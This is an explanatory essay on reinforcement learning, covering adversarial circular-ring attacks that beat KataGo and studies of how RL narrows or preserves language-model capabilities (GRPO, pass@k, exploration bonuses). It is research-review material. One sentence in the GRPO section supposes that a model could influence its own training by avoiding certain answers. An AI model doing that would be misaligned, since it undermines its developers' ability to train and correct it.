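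In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves. Because the copy never changed, the adversary could keep exploiting any mistake it found.

The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

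The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the circular group.

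The adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs, so it has found a specific weakness rather than a better way to play. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

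### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from a point and its immediate neighbours. In a LessWrong discussion, Wu compared this to a game of telephone, because information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers.

Wu suggested that the network counts liberties in the same way. Each stone receives a running total from the neighbour on one side, adds its own liberties and passes the result to the neighbour on the other side. A second total travels in the opposite direction. If the group is a line of stones with two ends, every liberty reaches each stone once, and the two totals add up to the right answer.

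Suppose 30 stones form a ring with four liberties, each touching a different stone. Because the ring has no ends, after 29 steps a stone with no liberties of its own has received the same four liberties from both sides, so its count is eight. After another full circuit, its count would be 16. If the enemy group inside the ring has six liberties, the ring is losing the race to capture, but a count of eight or 16 puts it comfortably ahead.

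To judge rings correctly, the network would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears constantly in ordinary games.

Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions. In many of them, opening the ring removed the misjudgement, even when the enemy group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network makes the error by counting liberties. The person who started the discussion doubted that the account was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large loop, so the method should work on them. Wu was more than 70% confident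 that the flaw came mainly from combining a convolutional network with scarce data, even if some details of the explanation were wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels, each a map of values across the board, differed strongly. A later version of KataGo that had trained on circular positions gave different values in the same channels, much as if the ring had been opened.

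These channels might record the loop itself, or only a change in the network's prediction of which stones will survive. The researchers could have tested this by altering the channels and checking whether KataGo's judgement changed, but they report only the comparison. Haoxing Du, who had studied the internals of another Go program, Leela Zero, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". So there is still no direct evidence from inside the network for the method Wu described.

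### Why self-play seldom supplies the lesson

Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. A counting method that fails only on such rings therefore works in more than 99.9% of games. Rare positions also have little effect on training, so a better method would improve the network's results very little.

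Self-play may add to the problem because the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, it won't try to capture that ring when playing the other side. The error then goes untested, as in a self-confirming equilibrium in game theory. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

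KataGo's developers provided a partial test when they tried to fix the flaw. In December 2022 they set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions where the circular attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, Wu reported that KataGo's predictions for many of these positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. Because so few added examples made such a difference, Wu inferred that these positions must have arisen naturally in far less than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games.

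This is strong evidence that scarcity contributed to the error. The reward for winning and the way the network learned from each game stayed the same, but the new starting positions put KataGo in fights it would seldom have reached on its own.

### New rings defeat the repaired networks

The extra positions made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a circular group.

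Tseng and colleagues continued testing adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They also gave KataGo much more of the experience it had lacked. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo on a mixture in which 18% of games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In a third test, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other part in a single layer.

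Most of the results below come from these two teams' papers. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies their research. In each case, the attacker had trained against the program in question or a closely related version of it, and won with a circular attack:

| Program | Attempted repair | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
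| KataGo, May 2023 | circular starting positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | circular starting positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | circular starting positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | circular starting positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 18% of games against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | a different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

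The table shows that, for each program, a new attacker could find a ring that worked. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used a larger, more oblong ring than the original attack. The table doesn't rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. But the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computing power as the defence, won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defence's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The training therefore gave KataGo some protection when it could search deeply.

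*Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, describes how that separate attacker sets its trap by leading KataGo to include "bamboo joints" in the ring. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent takes one of those points, the owner takes the other and stays connected. The joint is normally a strong shape, but here connecting KataGo's stones also closed the ring.

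One participant in the LessWrong discussion had predicted that a network unable to recognise circles in general might instead learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, forget this while learning the same for another corner, and keep repeating the cycle. The nine rounds are evidence against such forgetting, because with at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. It kept what it had learned about the old circles, but that knowledge did not carry over well enough to new ones.

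### Is the design of the network to blame?

The vision transformer learned only from its own games. The researchers estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

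This result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the flaw. A transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, although it could still learn a local method of judging groups that fails on rings. The test is also limited because the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and had far less training, at 563 GPU-days compared with more than 15,000. Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

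A later experiment suggests that network design does matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other alternating convolutional and transformer layers. Each network then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary's attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one.

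The networks also predicted who would end up owning the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, or "undecided", would give an error of 1. The mixed network was therefore confidently wrong much less often, but its predictions were on average no better than always predicting 0.

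Ju and colleagues tested their networks only against an adversary that had trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, so a new attacker might well beat the mixed network too. But the comparison shows, as the tandem experiments did, that two networks can learn different things from the same data.

In the same study, Ju and colleagues also examined a more familiar pattern, the *ladder*, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome may depend on a distant stone. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the fleeing group would escape. The probes were right 80% of the time on the mixed network and 59% on the convolutional one. The mixed network therefore probably represented ladders better, even though both networks had seen the same ones.

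The convolutional network had never played against itself, yet it was vulnerable to the circular attack. It was small and much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may reflect ordinary bad play. But human games also contain few large rings, which suggests that their scarcity matters more than who produced the data.

### Rarity and generalisation

Rarity could still explain the misjudgments, despite the failure of the nine rounds. Those rounds supplied many examples but little variety, because each used one adversary that relied on a particular kind of ring. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Circular fights vary in features such as the size of the ring, the number of liberties on each side, whether the ring has an eye, and whether the group inside can survive. These features combine in so many ways that nine adversaries could expose KataGo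 to only a small part of the range.

KataGo can learn very unusual positions when it trains on enough of them. In 2019, its developers wanted it to analyse a famous problem from a collection dating back to the 1700s, which some call the hardest Go problem in the world. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that about 70% of self-play games began from that problem or variations on it. The resulting network found new moves that advanced human understanding of the problem. But this training targeted one problem, so it is weak evidence that a similar effort would teach KataGo about circular groups of every kind.

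Human amateurs need far less experience than this. Tseng and colleagues say that the defense against the circular attack is easy to explain to a novice, and that the variations that defeated KataGo make little difference to people. An amateur who understands that a ring is still one group with a fixed number of liberties can apply this to rings of any size. KataGo did not learn this general rule from its vast experience with liberties and captures in ordinary groups.

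Rarity is therefore a good explanation of where the flaw arose, but not of the whole failure. A gap in the data does little harm if the method a network learned from other data also works there, as it did for the Othello network that never saw one of the opening moves. With KataGo, the easiest method for ordinary groups seems to give wrong answers for rings, and adding some rings to the data corrected the errors only for similar rings.

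### A common shape and a rule that rarely matters

Tseng and colleagues found another attack, which works without a circular group. The adversary gets KataGo to give it two stones, and it won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but this would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which Go's *superko* rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead.

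The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, unlike a large ring, but it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't apply. Wu found that KataGo's predictions for these positions were the same under every version of the superko rule, so the network seemed not to account for the rule's effect there. The network's input does mark moves that superko forbids, but these marks may come too late, since the mistake is to give away the stones earlier.

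Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from the many games in which the shape is harmless. If so, counting how often the shape appears in KataGo's games would mislead us about what the network has had a chance to learn. The relevant state includes the earlier positions and the rule as well as the stones on the board, and that combination is extremely rare. The trapped players in the beekeeping experiments also overlooked a combination of features.

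The gift is also puzzling because, as Tseng and colleagues note, KataGo would gain nothing from it even without the superko rule. Inexperience with the rule can explain why KataGo misses the danger, but not why it gives the stones away. More search fixes this error more easily than the error with circular groups, probably because the trouble appears within two or three moves.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

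The May 2024 version seems to be the newest one for which anyone has published results from a newly trained circular attack. KataGo's training continued after that, and *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's official site, indicates that work on its blind spots went on through 2025. According to the page, a very shallow network has too few layers to take in the whole board and may be unusually weak in fights involving very large groups. This fits Wu's account of how information travels, but the page doesn't mention rings.

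In May 2026, KataGo added experimental support for training transformers, and its developers have since released strong transformer networks. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the new design, but it gives no test of circular groups. The earlier vision transformer shows why such a test is needed to tell whether a new design judges these groups correctly.

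KataGo's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to how well it handles circular groups. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start and beat KataGo two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Many people had expected KataGo to win even with that handicap. Pelrine, by contrast, had used the circular attack to beat an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start.

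A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he described a chaotic style of play that slowly wears a program down and can win even when the player gives it nine stones. This sounds like the circular attack, but Ke didn't name a version of any program, so his description may apply only to older networks.

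## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model forms most of its concepts before reinforcement learning begins. Like the taxi transformers, it first learns to predict sequences that others produced, in this case a vast amount of mostly human text, so its own behaviour does not affect its training data. It trains on answers it samples itself only afterwards. Reward can therefore act through behaviour only late in training, when the network already makes many distinctions. This makes language models a hard test of the indirect channel.

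### Sampling, scoring and sampling again

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Designers choose the questions, so the policy does not affect the first state, but it largely determines the later ones.

In each round of training, the model samples several answers to a question and a program scores them, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model then samples the answers for the next round.

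When training compares each answer's score with the average for eight answers to the same question, the model learns nothing from the question if all eight are wrong. A model that gets a question right once in a thousand tries will have a right answer among its eight only 0.8% of the time. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that common algorithms make no progress when the starting model almost never gives a rewarded answer. A model could therefore, in principle, influence its own training by avoiding certain answers.

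### Success on one try and on many

Researchers often measure what a model can do by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its questions. Suppose a test has two questions, and training makes the model much better at question A while it stops solving question B:

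| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good as the untrained model on a single try. With seven or more tries, the untrained model does better because it eventually gets B right too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They used mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1 but fewer when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run,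 pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Given many tries, a base model might get more questions right than the trained model just by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to very hard questions. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. They also made the trained model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model.

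*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, so training had increased the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model even at large k. This result is expected from the indirect channel, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the learner would seldom have produced itself.

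### A model that can search

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports the opposite pattern for a model with 7 billion parameters that can look things up. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to search for the film first and then for the director. One copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, with a reward only for the right answer. Another learned to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions. The study then gave each model 64 tries at 100 new questions of the two-step kind, with up to five searches per try:

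| Model | Average success on one try | Questions solved in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 73 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the base model never solved and lost one that the base model had solved. By the study's measure this is a real expansion, though a small one, and it came from a plain task reward. On mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, the same comparison gave three gains and three losses, so several questions can switch between solved and unsolved by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur in 22% of cases with six changes. The contrast with imitation is stronger, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation did not,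 while the reverse was true of only one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

The study attributes the gain to "reweighting", meaning that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had. On the five questions gained, the base model usually found the right first article but failed to use it to form the right second search. Reinforcement learning did not narrow the range of searches. The reinforcement learner tried an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 14.7 for the imitator. A search engine also returns text the model might never have written, so an agent that searches may have more to learn from than a model working alone.

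A third version earned a small bonus for retrieving a set of articles that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. A hardware conflict stopped its training at step 700 of 1,000, when it solved 78 questions. The version without a bonus also solved 78 at step 850, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the bonus helped.

Whether reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve remains disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which prolonged training did extend what a model could solve. The experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the much larger training runs behind today's leading systems.

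### An objective that counts only the first try

Part of the narrowing may come from the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the logarithm of the success probability, which standard supervised learning would maximise:

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …]

If p is the probability that one try succeeds, then log p = −Σ (1−p)^k / k, summed over k ≥ 1. Each (1−p)^k is the probability that k tries all fail, so maximising log p improves pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, for every k at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum, so it maximises only pass@1.

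The difference matters most for hard questions. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. In the two-question example, dividing by p multiplies question B's weight by 50 and question A's by 3.3, so B counts 15 times as much relative to A as in ordinary training. In practice, the method averages over the right answers in a group instead of all the answers, so a question with no right answer in the group still contributes nothing. On mathematics problems, a model trained this way matched a GRPO-trained model's success with as little as a twentieth of the tries.

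### Paying for answers that differ

Tuyls and colleagues use a bonus to make the model sample more varied answers. They average the network's last-layer activity over all the tokens in an answer and compress the result into a list of 512 numbers, h. The reward for answer i is then

r_i + β × h_iᵀ C⁻¹ h_i, where C = λI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ

Here r_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term has the same form as the E3B bonus for exploring grids, with the sum in C running over all the answers in the group.

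Suppose seven of eight answers have the same h and the eighth has an h perpendicular to it. If every h has length 1 and λ is also 1, the seven similar answers each get a bonus of β/8 and the unusual one gets β/2. The unusual answer gets this bonus even if it is wrong, so β has to be small enough that the reward for correctness outweighs the bonus.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. The model trained with standard GRPO again did worse than the base model at large k. The model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model at large k, with a limited drop in performance at small k. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 tries as the GRPO-trained model did in 256. Its answers were also less likely under the base model than the base model's own answers, whereas standard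 GRPO had shifted the model towards answers that were already likely under the base model.

Like any bonus computed from learned features, this one misses differences that the network doesn't represent. In a separate test without training, the researchers used it to pick a small, varied set of answers from a large pool. Strong models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when the pool came from very random sampling, probably because incoherent answers look novel too. Since C is reset for each batch, an answer can count as unusual even if the model gave it in every earlier batch.

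A reward that changes over time may also preserve variety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) describes a model trained to write stories using scores from a judge model. With a fixed list of criteria, progress levelled off within a few hundred steps. When the researchers added criteria one at a time and had the judge compare stories in pairs, progress continued past 1,000 steps and the output kept more of its original entropy (a ratio of 0.93, against 0.73 with the fixed list). Because both the schedule and the scoring method changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

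### When a bonus favours familiar answers

Many language models also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between its policy π and a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training. To encourage exploration, some methods try to make the reward model optimistic about answers that nobody has compared yet, by giving it a bonus for assigning rewards that would let a policy score highly.

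Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that this bonus does not work as intended. With the usual penalty, any reward can be split into two parts:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + c

where π is the policy that the reward leads to and c is the same for every answer y to a given question. The preference data depend only on differences between rewards, so c cancels out. If r(y) is substituted into the bonus, everything except c cancels there too. The reward model can therefore increase its bonus by raising c for all answers equally, which leaves the policy exactly as it was.

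With some other penalties, the bonus is worse than useless. For the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, it amounts to

Σ π_ref(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

which is zero when π equals π_ref and negative otherwise, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The pull towards an answer is π_ref(y)/π(y). If the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the current policy gives each half the time, the pulls are 1.8 and 0.2. The familiar answer gets nine times the encouragement.

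Li and colleagues' remedy adds a term that favors answers the reference model seldom gives. In their experiments, this generally improved results and led the trained model to sample more of those answers. The proof does not apply to Tuyls and colleagues' bonus, which goes directly into the reward for each answer.

### Narrower output and lost concepts

Pass@k measures what a model writes, and a model may stop writing a kind of solution while still representing everything the solution requires. Pass@k can also miss solutions that the model writes only rarely. A question that the model gets right once in a thousand tries, on average, will look unsolvable in 256 tries about 77% of the time.

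Some recent studies examine a model's internal activity, for example with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites that activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature from the text that activates it. Du and colleagues built a dictionary for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used it to examine the model at 13 points during reinforcement learning. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned presentation, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas. Some features for the things and units mentioned in a problem grew weaker, but lower average activity doesn't mean the model lost them.

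To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added them to the base model's activity. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of this early gain came from presenting answers in a form the scoring program could read. A further 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found arithmetic features that the trained model needed, but adding them to the base model recovered only a little of the gain.

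Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same mathematics questions. They used a *crosscoder*, which builds a single dictionary of features for several models. Supervised training added many features that the base model lacked and dropped many that it had, while reinforcement learning kept most of the original features. However, the supervised model learned from a teacher's written reasoning and the reinforcement learning model from its own answers, so the two differed in their data as well as in how they learned from it.

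Shi and colleagues then took questions that the model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and picked out features that were more active on them than before the training. Amplifying 50 of these features in a base model with 4 billion parameters corrected between 21% and 38% of its wrong answers on five tests outside mathematics. This suggests that the base model already had much of the necessary knowledge. However, on a four-option test, switching every wrong answer to another option at random would correct a third of them, so most of these gains need comparing with the effect of amplifying random features. In a larger model, the correction rate on one science test was 56%, which is harder to explain by random switching.

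Learning to use tools may change features more. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used a crosscoder with part of its dictionary reserved for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The reserved features formed a distinct group related to tool use, but they did not account for the whole difference in ability between the two models.

### Why training on one's own answers forgets less

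Training on a new task often damages a model's older abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less of this damage than supervised training that reaches the same skill on the new task. In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers tested all four combinations of these two features on science questions. They found that the source of the data mattered, because both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities better, with or without the wrong ones.

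Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its right answers gives a mixture of 75% A and 25% B. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all the distributions that contain only right answers, this one is closest to the original model. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the model instead learned to copy a teacher who always gave B, the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

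How far a model had moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition task and 71% in language models. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from this measure, so it supports the explanation but doesn't fully cover it. To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, another test used supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model. The resulting model forgot no more than the reinforcement-trained one had. Reward could affect it only through the data, as with the copy that imitated saved answers.

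Forgetting here means lower scores on older tests, so it is again a measure of output. Changes in the network's internal activity explained only 52–55% of the variation in the small task, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the mechanism behind the damage has yet to be explained.

None of these studies tested whether a model still represented the distinctions needed for questions it stopped solving during reinforcement learning. Nor did any vary the reward, record how often the model's own answers involved a particular concept, and then test that concept with both a probe and an intervention. The studies of internal features mostly tracked gains, so they provide little evidence about losses. A first step would be to give the trained model the opening lines of a solution it no longer produces. If it finished the solution as reliably as the base model did, it would probably have kept the concepts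 needed for the rest and only become less likely to start that way.
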